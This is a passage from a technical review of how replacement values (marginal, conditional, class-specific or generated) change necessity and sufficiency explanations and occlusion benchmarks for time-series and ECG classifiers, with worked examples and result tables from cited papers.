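Conditional replacement draws the new values from $p(x_{\text{removed}} \mid x_{\text{kept}})$, the distribution of the removed part among records that agree with this one everywhere else. It tests whether the removed part carries information that the rest lacks. No two ECGs agree in thousands of entries, so someone has to train a model of this distribution, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that that model's errors carry over to the explanation.

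One can also draw replacements from a single class. Filling in ST segments from healthy records tests whether the infarction label would remain if the segment looked healthy, which is probably what a cardiologist wants to know. Marginal draws sometimes put a raised segment back. If 30 percent of the training records show a raised segment, and any raised segment keeps the label, marginal replacement can change the label in at most 70 percent of draws, while draws from healthy records might change it every time. The choice of class also matters because some other conditions raise the ST segment too. For example, segments from patients with pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, might leave the label unchanged.

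Finally, a network can learn the replacement. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, describe a new version of TimeX++ that does this in two ways. To test sufficiency, they fill everything outside the mask with background noise and train a network to turn the result into a realistic record. The training loss partly rewards preserving the original prediction, so a success shows that *some* filling keeps the label, whereas an average over draws shows how often fillings keep it. To produce counterfactual examples, they train another network to change the entries inside the mask until the label becomes a chosen target class, adding variation during training based on random records of that class. This tests whether some change to the marked part can produce the target label, and a strong enough network will often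 find one unless the penalty on unrealistic records prevents it.

### One value, three answers

Suppose a classifier predicts "abnormal" whenever one particular value is above 0, and the observed value is 1.5. We replace it with draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the mean is 1, a draw is at or below 0 with probability 0.16, so the necessity is 0.16. The necessity is 0.50 if the mean is 0, and 0.84 if the mean is $-1$.

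All three numbers are correct. Suppose that abnormal records average 1 and healthy records average $-1$. This record's value hardly matters compared with other abnormal records, because most of them would get the same label, but it matters a lot compared with healthy records. Pooling equal numbers of both gives 0.50 again. A constant replacement either always changes the label, as $-0.1$ does, or never changes it, as 0.1 does.

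### When the rest of the record gives the value away

Now suppose there are two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each standard normal, with a correlation of 0.9. The classifier predicts "abnormal" if $x_1 > 0$ and ignores $x_2$. The record has $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 2$.

Under marginal replacement, half of the draws for $x_1$ change the label. Conditional replacement draws $x_1$ given $x_2 = 2$. For two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, this conditional distribution has mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$, here 1.8 and 0.19. The standard deviation is 0.436, so 0 lies 4.13 standard deviations below the mean, and about 2 draws in 100,000 change the label. Conditional replacement therefore makes $x_1$ look unnecessary, even though it is the only input the classifier uses.

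By the complement identity, if $x_1$ is not necessary, then $x_2$ is sufficient, here with probability 0.99998. The classifier ignores $x_2$, yet $x_2$ counts as enough to secure the prediction. This is true in the sense that anyone who knows that $x_2 = 2$ can predict the label with near certainty. The smile detector of Bharti and colleagues behaved similarly when the generated mouths still smiled.

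Conditional replacement gives a high score when the removed value is surprising. With $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = -2$, a very rare combination, almost every draw would be negative and the necessity of $x_1$ would be 0.99998, even though the classifier uses $x_1$ in the same way in both records.

### Roughness added by independent draws

In a series with variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values, the difference between neighbours has variance $2\sigma^2(1 - 0.95) = 0.1\sigma^2$. If we draw the values independently with the same variance, as in Equation 2, the difference has variance $2\sigma^2$, which is 20 times as large.

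Suppose a classifier predicts "normal" as long as the average squared difference between neighbours is below $0.2\sigma^2$, and the record has 1,000 steps with an average of $0.1\sigma^2$. Replacing 60 consecutive steps with independent draws affects 61 differences and raises the average to about $0.216\sigma^2$. The label usually changes, wherever the 60 steps lie, so every stretch of that length looks necessary. The change is caused by the replacement values, not by the loss of the original ones. The shape of the mask also matters. Replacing 30 scattered entries raises the average almost as much as replacing 60 consecutive ones, because each scattered entry affects two differences.

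Other replacements affect roughness differently. A constant makes the stretch too smooth, apart from a jump at either end. A stretch copied from another record has the right roughness inside but adds a jump at each end, which raises the average roughness only to about $0.104\sigma^2$. Conditional draws leave the roughness unchanged on average. One check is to replace a randomly chosen stretch of the same length. If the score is just as high there, the score for the marked stretch does not show that it was special.

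### Two classifiers that agree on every real record

Off-manifold inputs cause trouble even without noise. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe the data manifold with equations. If $d$ hidden variables generate $n$ features, the features satisfy $n - d$ constraints, apart from noise. In an ECG, one constraint is that lead I plus lead III minus lead II equals zero. Adding a multiple of this expression to one of a classifier's inputs therefore doesn't change its output on any real record.

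Suppose one classifier uses only lead II, and another uses the sum of leads I and III instead. Lead II equals that sum, so the classifiers agree on every patient. If we replace lead II marginally, only the first classifier's output changes, so lead II looks necessary for the first classifier and irrelevant to the second. If we replace it conditionally on leads I and III, the new lead II equals the old one, so it looks unnecessary for both. Leads I and III also look unnecessary when replaced this way, because any two of the three leads determine the third.

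### The argument for marginal replacement

Most of the dispute over these two replacements concerns Shapley values, but it applies to any removal test. (The literature often says "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional.) Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement roughly as follows:

1. The explanation is about a program. Its inputs cause its output, however the measured quantities affect one another in the world.
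2. One can set some inputs of a program to any values without affecting the others.
3. When one holds the kept inputs fixed, the removed ones therefore follow their ordinary joint distribution, regardless of what the kept ones show.

In Pearl's notation, the average output is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_{\text{kept}} = x_{\text{kept}})] = \mathbb{E}[F(x_{\text{kept}}, X_{\text{removed}})]$, where $Y$ is the program's output, not the patient's diagnosis.

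Janzing and colleagues' main example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two binary inputs that are always equal. When both are 1, conditional replacement gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of $1/4$, although the function does not depend on it. Marginal replacement gives 0. In theory, SHAP used conditional replacement, but its software used marginal replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

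They also ran experiments with linear functions, in which marginal replacement came closer to the true contributions. This adds little to the argument, because they define the true contribution of an input with coefficient $\alpha$ as $\alpha$ times the input minus its mean, which is exactly the Shapley value under marginal replacement.

### The argument for conditional replacement

Frye and colleagues start from different premises:

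1. Training controls a model's behaviour only on data like the training data. Elsewhere the outputs can be more or less anything.
2. Marginal draws combine values that do not occur together, so they test the model where its behaviour is uncontrolled.
3. Two models that agree on all realistic data should get the same explanation.

Rozenfeld, who favours marginal replacement, illustrates the second premise well in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024). He considers a function of $x_1$ and an indicator $x_2$ that is 1 exactly when $x_1$ is positive. With simple coefficients, the function is $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2$. A regression formula and a decision tree can both fit it perfectly on possible data and still differ on impossible combinations. At $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 1$, for example, the formula gives $-4$, while a tree that splits on $x_2$ first gives about 0. Suppose outputs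 below $-1$ are labelled "low". The record $(-2, 0)$ has the output $-2$, so its label is "low". Replacing $x_2$ marginally puts in a 1 half the time, which never changes the label with the formula but changes it in half of the draws with the tree.

Frye and colleagues show how such combinations can distort an explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 values each. In a normal point, all the values lie near the same number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five lie near the other number. A detector learned to find the outliers without error, so a correct explanation should rank those five values highest. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations did not rank them highest at the lowest noise level, and two thirds did not at the highest. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Mixing a point near 0 with a point near 1 produces a new outlier, so marginal replacement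 introduced the same pattern that the explanation was supposed to account for.

The third premise is harder to accept. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The predictions stayed the same for 98.5 percent of the data. Marginal replacement now gave sex a score of zero, while conditional replacement gave it a similar score in both networks. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias. This is a serious risk for readers who take the zero to mean that the network treats men and women alike. But the zero correctly reflects how little the adjusted network responds to the entry for sex, and someone debugging it may need to know that.

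The ECG classifiers show the same conflict. If a fault corrupts the data for lead II, the classifier that uses lead II fails and the other does not. Marginal replacement reveals this difference, but conditional replacement cannot, because by design it gives both classifiers the same explanation. But if a doctor wants to know whether lead II adds anything to the other two leads, conditional replacement correctly shows that it does not.

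Covert and colleagues also argue from probability theory that conditional replacement is the only kind consistent with the standard axioms. If we read the average output as the probability of the label given the kept features alone, it must equal the conditional average. In the example with $x_2 = 2$, that probability is 0.99998, whereas marginal replacement would give 0.50. Frye and colleagues checked this reading on survey data about drug use by training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. The gain in accuracy from each feature agreed with its conditional score. The argument is sound if the goal is the best guess from incomplete data. Janzing and colleagues instead want the program's response to a changed input, and the axioms do not require that response to equal the best guess.

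### Attempts to settle the dispute

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, they ranked each applicant's features by importance and set them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. They then used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because a sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional replacement spreads credit over the whole group.

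The design of the loan test favours marginal replacement, because the test changes one input and leaves the correlated ones alone. A real applicant who raises her income might also change her debts and her number of accounts, and neither kind of replacement determines how those would change. The gene test is about the disease, not the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend marginal replacement for most work that aims to explain a model itself.

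Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the compromise and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed". He shows that, with two inputs, the conditional Shapley value is the average of the causal value if the first input causes the second and the causal value if the second causes the first. Conditional replacement therefore treats every correlation as causation in both directions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) similarly reports that causal scores equal the marginal ones if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional ones if the inputs influence each other in a cycle. This is a good reason not to read conditional scores as effects, but the objection does not apply to Frye and colleagues, who read them as the model's dependence on the information in each feature.

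Rozenfeld considers the problems of marginal replacement practical. In French car insurance data, very young drivers rarely have the best claims score, so his remedy is to draw replacements only from drivers of the same age. He then uses the fact that age affects the claims score, and not the reverse, to give age its share of the credit. This amounts to conditioning on age with a causal justification.

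*RelShap* (2026) describes another compromise, which uses marginal draws but excludes combinations that a separate model classifies as unrealistic. In the example with $x_2 = 2$, this method would probably exclude the negative values of $x_1$, which are the only ones that change the label. The result would then be the same as with conditional replacement.

The field has not settled on a default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. The second paper and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) both make the choice depend on the question being asked, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues did.

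A necessity explanation is meant to show what the classifier's prediction could have done without, which favours marginal replacement. Conditional replacement also has a drawback when the series is densely sampled. Suppose the series with correlation 0.95 is normal and each value depends on the past only through the previous one. Given its two neighbours, a single value then has a standard deviation of only $0.23\sigma$, so a conditional draw hardly changes it. In the middle of a gap of ten values, the standard deviation is $0.52\sigma$. Small parts therefore look unnecessary because their surroundings nearly determine them. But the roughness example shows that marginal scores can be meaningless too, unless the classifier behaves sensibly on the altered records.

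### Choosing a reference value for a latent factor

Marginal and conditional replacement coincide when the inputs are independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors and changing those, which would avoid having to choose between the two. TimePNS partly does this by intervening on latent factors, but only their noise terms are independent. It also still requires a choice of replacement, in the form of the reference value $\tilde z_{\tau,k}$.

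In their main text, Ma and colleagues set the factor to "a reference value" and do not say how they choose it. It could be zero, the average over the training data, the average within the record, or a value from a healthy patient. These choices can give different scores, and some have no fixed meaning, because the training data do not determine the scale of a factor.

Let a factor $z$ be standard normal, and suppose that another training run learns the same factor as $w = e^z$. In the first run, the average is $z = 0$. In the second, the average of $w$ is $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, which corresponds to $z = 0.5$. Let the observed value be $z = 1$, and let the classifier predict "abnormal" when $z$ exceeds 0.3. Setting the factor to its average changes the label in the first run but not in the second. Both runs describe the same data, and both follow the same rule. Setting the factor to zero is worse,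 since $w = 0$ corresponds to no value of $z$ at all. (With $e^z + 0.01z$, which satisfies IDOL's theorem, the average corresponds to $z = 0.497$.)

The median avoids this problem. The median of $w$ is 1, which corresponds to $z = 0$, and the medians correspond in the same way under any increasing or decreasing change of scale. Taking the factor's value from another encoded record also works, because the value represents the same real state in either run. This method averages the classifier's output over many such draws. In the example, 62 percent of the draws change the label in both runs if the propagation is exact.

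Draws have another advantage over a single reference value. If the observed factor equals the reference value, the intervention changes nothing and the score is zero, however strongly the classifier depends on the factor. For example, if the reference is the average heart rate, a patient with an average heart rate would get a score of zero for heart rate. Janzing and colleagues accept the equivalent result for ordinary inputs because they want to explain why an output differs from the average. But a necessity score is supposed to show whether the prediction depends on the factor, so the zero is misleading.

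Intervening on latent factors doesn't guarantee a realistic series either. Suppose a factor follows $z_t = 0.95\,z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ and has variance 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.31. If the previous value is 2, setting the current value to the median, 0, requires a noise value of $-1.9$, about six standard deviations from its mean. The decoded series would have a sudden jump rarely seen in real records.

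One could instead redraw only the noise. Because the noise terms are independent, their marginal and conditional distributions are the same, and the new series is one that the model could have produced. But redrawing the noise at one step gives a new value of $1.9$ plus or minus about $0.31$, so the factor barely changes. Redrawing it for 14 steps in a row changes the factor more. The last value then has mean 0.98 and standard deviation 0.87, and falls below 0 in about 13 percent of draws. But this tests the necessity of 14 steps of noise, whereas TimePNS scores one factor at one time step.

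## How far the replacement changes the results in experiments

Trained networks are a fairer test of the replacement's effect than invented classifiers, which can be designed to make almost any replacement look decisive. Several groups have kept the classifier, the records and the explanations fixed and changed only the replacement values. Most used occlusion tests, which are used to grade explanation methods rather than to explain single records, but every step of such a test is a removal test on one record.

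### The degradation score

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used an occlusion test called the degradation score. It starts from an explanation that ranks the time steps of a record by relevance. One replaces the most relevant steps first, a few more at each stage, and notes the probability of the predicted class each time. One then returns to the intact record and does the same with the least relevant steps first. With $p_i^{\text{most}}$ and $p_i^{\text{least}}$ for the probabilities at stage $i$ of $m$, the score is

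$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\big).$$

Suppose replacing the most relevant steps first lowers the probability to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and replacing the least relevant first lowers it to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The differences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is their mean, 0.47. A score near zero means the order made little difference, and a negative score means the steps ranked least relevant mattered more.

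The subtraction keeps the score near zero when a replacement lowers the probability anywhere it is placed, as independent draws did in the roughness example, because both curves then fall together. Baer and colleagues replaced 2 percent of the steps at a time, up to 50 percent. At 50 percent, one altered record lacks the top-ranked half of the steps and the other keeps only that half, so the score combines a necessity test with a sufficiency test.

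An average over records can hide a difference between classes. For two classes with average scores $\mathrm{DS}_0$ and $\mathrm{DS}_1$, the class-adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\cdot\tfrac12\,\big|\mathrm{DS}_1 - \mathrm{DS}_0\big|,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ is the overall average and Baer and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. (With more classes, they average the gap over all pairs.) If both classes contribute equally many records, the overall average lies halfway between the two class scores, and subtracting half the gap leaves the lower one. The adjusted score is then simply the score of the worse class, and the better class has $2\,\overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \mathrm{DS}_c$. Baer and colleagues sampled 300 test records per class, so this should hold at least approximately for their two-class datasets.

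### What happens on real series

They used four public single-channel datasets: FordA, FordB and Wafer, with two classes each, and ElectricDevices, with seven. They trained two kinds of network, ResNet and InceptionTime, and ranked the time steps with five explanation methods. Four of the methods use gradients, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. The fifth, feature occlusion, is a removal test.

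Baer and colleagues tried nine constants from $-2$ to 2, as well as six named replacements. The series have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the constants are in units of standard deviations. The next table shows the results for Wafer, a set of sensor readings, with InceptionTime and feature occlusion. The last column follows from the other two by the formula above.

| Replacement | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
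|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Maximum of the record minus the value | 0.244 | 0.009 | 0.479 |
| Value with its sign flipped | 0.134 | 0.008 | 0.260 |
| Uniform noise over the record's range | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.196 |
| Average of the preceding tenth of the record | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Normal noise with the record's mean and spread | $-0.204$ | $-0.419$ | 0.011 |

The rankings being graded are the same in every row. With zeros as the replacement, the explanations look good for one class and uninformative for the other, but with normal noise they look uninformative for one class and badly wrong for the other.

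The choice of replacement also changes which explanation method scores highest. On the same data and network, feature occlusion has the highest average score of the five methods with zeros and the lowest with normal noise. Gradient SHAP rises from 0.050 with zeros to 0.177 with noise, the highest of the five. This may be partly because feature occlusion itself relies on a replacement, so an occlusion test that uses similar values would favour it.

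Normal noise, the closest of the six replacements to the independent draws in TimePNS, is a poor choice on some datasets but not all. With InceptionTime and feature occlusion, it scores higher than zeros on FordB (0.182 against 0.103) but lower on FordA (0.141 against 0.205). The scores also depend on the network. On Wafer, the local average gives feature occlusion a score of 0.329 with ResNet, the highest of the six, but only 0.058 with InceptionTime.

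The constant replacements isolate the effect best because they differ only in level. For Wafer, InceptionTime and feature occlusion, the class-adjusted score is $-0.423$ at $-1.5$, $-0.337$ at $-1$, 0.018 at $-0.5$ and 0.056 at 1, the highest value. Moving the constant by half a standard deviation, from $-1$ to $-0.5$, changes the result for the worse class from clearly wrong to roughly uninformative.

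Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate certain values with certain classes. If low values are typical of class 0, writing them into a class 0 record adds evidence for that class instead of removing it. Almost nothing in class 0 records would then count as necessary in a test that uses those values, however good the explanation is. They do not test this mechanism directly, but it fits the strong effect of the constant's level.

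Another mechanism is also possible. A classifier might look for a fault pattern and predict "normal" when it finds none. Replacing part of a normal record rarely creates the pattern, so no part of the record is necessary for "normal" under any ordinary replacement, and the low score for that class would be correct. Something like this may be happening on FordB, where the scores for class 0 stay close to zero under all six named replacements while those for class 1 vary a lot.

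An average over records can therefore depend heavily on the mix of classes. In the Wafer test data, 89 percent of the records belong to one class. With class scores of 0.54 and 0.016, the average over the test set would be about 0.48 if the larger class had the higher score and 0.07 if it had the lower one. Without the class scores, a reader can learn little from either average about the quality of the explanations.

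Baer and colleagues also report that the replacements with the highest average scores often show the largest differences between classes. This is to be expected in most rows of the table, where the worse class scores near zero. A high average can then only come from the other class, which also increases the difference between the two.

They relate their results to an earlier benchmark of 16 replacements. Whichever replacement was used, at most 60 percent of the records in most datasets changed their label. Class differences could account for some of the records whose label never changed. The evidence covers only four single-channel datasets and two kinds of network, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a twelve-lead ECG.

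### When the location of the pattern is known

Nobody knows which time steps an explanation should mark on real series, so Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built eight artificial datasets for *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*. Each record has 150 steps of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The classes differ in the pattern's height in four datasets (1 in class 0, 2 in class 1) and in its length in the other four (30 or 60 steps).

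They trained the same two kinds of network and compared two ways of grading explanations. The first is the degradation score, with zeros or standard normal noise as the replacement. The second measures how well the explanation locates the pattern's time steps, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is high if the top-ranked steps lie inside the pattern and cover most of it. They rescale it so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For example, a pattern of 60 steps fills 40 percent of the record, so a random ranking would have an area of about 0.4, and an area of 0.7 becomes $(0.7-0.4)/(1-0.4) = 0.5$.

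The location and degradation scores largely contradict each other. Averaged over methods and networks, the location score is higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score is higher for class 0 in six of the eight. Within each class of each dataset, the rank correlation between the two scores lies between $-0.18$ and 0.291, so an explanation that locates the pattern well is hardly more likely to do well in the occlusion test.

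The replacement accounts for some of the contradiction. Take InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients and the dataset with trends of different lengths:

| Score | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.208 | 0.306 |
| Degradation, zeros | 0.066 | 0.404 |
| Degradation, normal noise | 0.259 | 0.135 |

With zeros, the occlusion test favours the same class as the location score. With noise, it favours the other one.

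The experiment's design would produce a class difference even if the explanations were perfect. Baer and colleagues replace exactly as many steps as the pattern has, so a perfect ranking removes the whole pattern. If noise replaces it, records from both classes become little more than noise, and the classifier will tend to give them all the same label. That label matches one of the two classes, so removing the pattern changes the prediction only for records from the other class. The pattern would have a high PN in one class and a PN near 0 in the other, although the classifier needs it to tell the classes apart.

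Which class gets the low score depends on how the classifier labels a record without a pattern, and every training record has one. With ResNet, Integrated Gradients, zeros as the replacement and sine waves of different heights, the degradation score is 0.78 for class 0 and $-0.07$ for class 1, as if the network assigned records without a pattern to class 1. Class 0 would seem the more natural label, because its pattern is weaker or shorter. Baer and colleagues do not report the network's output on such records, so this assignment is a guess, but it would explain how the occlusion test can favour the class whose pattern is harder to locate.

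The location score isn't a definitive measure of correctness either. Baer and colleagues point out that a high score requires an explanation to cover the entire pattern, while a model may properly use only part of it. To distinguish a level shift of 30 steps from one of 60, for example, a network needs only the two edges. An explanation that marked just the edges would describe this network correctly but score poorly, because it would miss most of the steps in between. The level shifts do have low scores on both measures. The datasets are also very simple, with one channel and one compact pattern per record.

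### Filling a segment with values from one class

A more useful test on the artificial datasets would replace a class 1 pattern with a class 0 pattern instead of noise. *Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2024) does something similar on real data with a method called CausalConceptTS. The method divides each series into segments, such as the parts of a heartbeat, and fills a chosen segment with values from a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise from random values step by step. The model takes the rest of the record as input, so the new values can continue it smoothly.

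They compare two attributions for each segment. The "associational" one uses a diffusion model trained on all classes:

$$A = \log_2 F(X) - \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[F(X_{\text{any class}})\big].$$

The "causal" one uses a model trained only on the record's own class and another trained only on a baseline class, usually healthy people:

$$C = \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[F(X_{\text{own class}})\big] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[F(X_{\text{baseline}})\big].$$

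Here $F$ is the probability of the class in question, the subscript indicates the filler's training data, and each expectation is an average over 40 fillings. An attribution of 1 means that the first probability is twice the second. The comparison shows what happens when both replacements are reasonably realistic and differ mainly in the class they come from. It doesn't settle whether the second formula should be called "causal".

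In the drought task, a classifier uses six months of daily weather data in 18 channels to predict whether the coming week will bring drought. Precipitation has the largest positive attribution of all channels when the filling comes from one class, but a negative attribution when it comes from all classes. The choice of filling therefore determines whether the rainfall record appears to support the prediction of drought or count against it. In one segment, humidity and dew point at two metres also have positive attributions only with the class-specific filling.

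The ECG task uses twelve-lead recordings and asks the classifier to separate infarctions of the lower heart wall from healthy hearts.

| Part of the heartbeat | Filling from all classes | Filling from one class |
|---|---|---|
| QRS complex (the sharp spike), leads II, III and aVF | positive | positive |
| T wave (the rounded wave after it), lead III | negative | positive |
| P wave (the small wave before the spike), lead I | not positive | positive |
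| P wave, lead II | positive | positive |
| P wave, lead III | negative | positive |

The two fillings give similar attributions for the spike, where a past infarction typically shows, but different ones for the smaller waves. In a third task, which separates people with schizophrenia from healthy people by their brain waves, the attributions from the general filling were also inconsistent across channels.

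Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff prefer the class-specific results because they match the medical and meteorological literature more closely. This argument holds only if the classifier has learned the relationships described in that literature. If it had learned a shortcut instead, a faithful explanation would not match the literature. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff leave to future work the use of artificial datasets with a known causal structure, which would avoid this problem.

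Besides the filling, the formulas differ in what they compare. $A$ compares a single output with an average, and the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. Suppose generated rainfall gives a drought probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, and real rainfall gives the same split across records. The attribution should average zero. But the average output is 0.6, so records at 0.9 get $\log_2(0.9/0.6) = 0.58$, records at 0.3 get $\log_2(0.3/0.6) = -1$, and the mean is $-0.21$. $C$ compares two averages, so it does not have this bias. Some of the negative values in the associational results could therefore come from the formula rather than the filling, and the drought results do not separate the two effects.

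$C$ has its own drawback as a measure of necessity. It never uses the patient's actual segment, because the first term replaces that segment with one typical of the patient's class. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff expect the result to be close to $F(X)$, and for typical patients it probably is. For a patient with an infarction but an unremarkable T wave, however, $C$ would measure how a typical infarction's T wave affects the prediction.

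The fillings are not fully realistic either. A model trained on healthy hearts has to fill in part of a record that shows an infarction elsewhere, and its training data contained no such records. To score a single channel, the method generates the segment in all channels and then restores the original values in the others. This prevents the model from inferring the original values from correlated channels, but the generated rainfall may not fit the actual temperature on the same day. The position and length of each segment also stay fixed, although some heart conditions show up as a wider spike.

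### Does realism settle the choice?

Methods that generate their replacements aim to keep the altered series close to real data. *TIMING* (2025) raises the same concern about the intermediate series in Integrated Gradients, arguing that they ignore the relationships between time steps and fall outside the data distribution. It builds temporal structure into the method. By its metrics, ordinary Integrated Gradients already outperforms more recent methods, and the modified version does better still. Zheng and colleagues get a different ranking with location scores when the classifier is a transformer. On their synthetic dataset FreqShapes, the area under the precision-recall curve is then 0.752 for Integrated Gradients, 0.832 for TimeX and 0.891 for TimeX++. With a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients is ahead of TimeX++, at 0.991 to 0.913.

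Zheng and colleagues also measured how realistic different replacements are, in three ways. They estimated the density of the training data and looked up how high it is at each altered record. They computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and the original data, and a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two sets of series as groups. These are the results for a synthetic dataset with one channel, SeqComb-UV:

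| Replacement outside the mask | Log density (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) | Discrepancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-90.1$ | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| Mean | $-83.0$ | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Noise drawn from the data distribution | $-100.1$ | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| Series generated by TimeX++ | $-57.9$ | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Random noise is the least realistic choice by the first two measures and the most realistic by the third. On the other three synthetic datasets, TimeX++ has the best value on every measure, but noise still has the lowest density and a lower discrepancy than zeros. Advice to choose the most realistic replacement is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how to measure realism. The good results of TimeX++ also call for some caution, because its training loss contains a term that rewards closeness to a reference distribution.

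Zheng and colleagues tested how much that term helps the explanations by removing it. The area under the precision-recall curve fell on all three datasets. It fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on FreqShapes, but only from 0.759 to 0.748 on a dataset with four channels and from 0.660 to 0.642 on an ECG dataset.

Their occlusion tests on real data still use crude replacements, and these affect the results far more. They replaced the 10 percent of entries that each explanation ranked highest, either with the feature's mean or with zeros, and measured how well the classifier could still separate the classes. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A lower value is supposed to mean a better explanation. On the Epilepsy dataset, they found:

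| Method that ranked the entries | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Dynamask | 0.816 | 0.361 |
| TimeX | 0.852 | 0.454 |
| TimeX++ | 0.845 | 0.355 |

Dynamask, an earlier method based on masks, ranks first when the replacement values are means, and TimeX++ ranks first when they are zeros. The best method also changes on two of the other four datasets. Several of these leads are smaller than the reported error, so the order is uncertain. The fall from 0.816 to 0.361, however, is much larger than the error.

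Some scores fall below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. If the replacement only removed information, the classifier could do no worse than guess. At 0.361, it ranks the classes the wrong way round more often than not. Either the zeros act as evidence for the wrong class, or the values left in the record do. In both cases, a lower score does not simply mean that the explanation found more of what the classifier needed. Filling random entries with zeros barely lowers the score, so the effect depends on where the zeros go as well as on their value.

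A realistic replacement would remove some of these artefacts. A sensor would not plausibly have measured a constant value 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for half of a record, so one can reasonably disregard the score of $-0.423$ that this replacement produced on Wafer. Realism narrows the range of defensible answers, but it cannot reduce the range to one, because there are usually several realistic replacements that represent different alternatives. For example, the rainfall of a typical week and the rainfall of a week without drought are both realistic, but a drought prediction may depend on how the observed rainfall differs from one and not on how it differs from the other.

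Better generators could even widen some disagreements, because they reproduce differences between healthy and ill patients that a crude generator may blur. If the classifier responds to those differences, the necessity scores from healthy and from ill replacements will differ more.

Baer and colleagues recommend testing each record with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. For example, replacing a patient's ST segment with one from a healthy heart might change an infarction label, while replacing it with one from a patient with pericarditis might not. This would show that the classifier needs the segment to distinguish the patient from healthy people, but not that it needs the segment to rule out pericarditis. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

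## From necessity scores to an explanation: the TimePNS method and its tests

Intervening on a latent factor gives a score for that factor at one time step. A cardiologist wants to know which stretches of the ECG mattered, so TimePNS has to convert many of these scores into a mask on the raw record. Ma and colleagues do this in two training stages, and the conversion changes what the result means.

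### Stage I: a mask that preserves the prediction

Stage I trains the latent model and, alongside it, a mask extractor $g_\theta$. The extractor is a network that takes a record and returns a probability $\pi_{t,d}$ for every entry. During training, each entry of the mask $M$ is 1 with that probability, and the extractor minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{suff}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{js}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{js}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{mask}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mask}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{con}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}.$$

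- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{js}}$ is the sufficiency term. It measures how far the classifier's output moves (by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions) when the marked entries keep their values and independent Gaussian draws fill the rest.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mask}}$ pulls every $\pi_{t,d}$ towards a chosen value $r$. Without it, marking the whole record would be a perfect solution. With $r = 0.1$, an entry costs 0.11 at $\pi = 0$ and 2.30 at $\pi = 1$, so marking an entry pays only if it helps to preserve the output. With $r = 0.5$, both cost 0.69 and the term no longer favours small masks.
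- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring probabilities in each channel. Ten consecutive ones cause two jumps and ten isolated ones cause twenty, so this term favours unbroken stretches.

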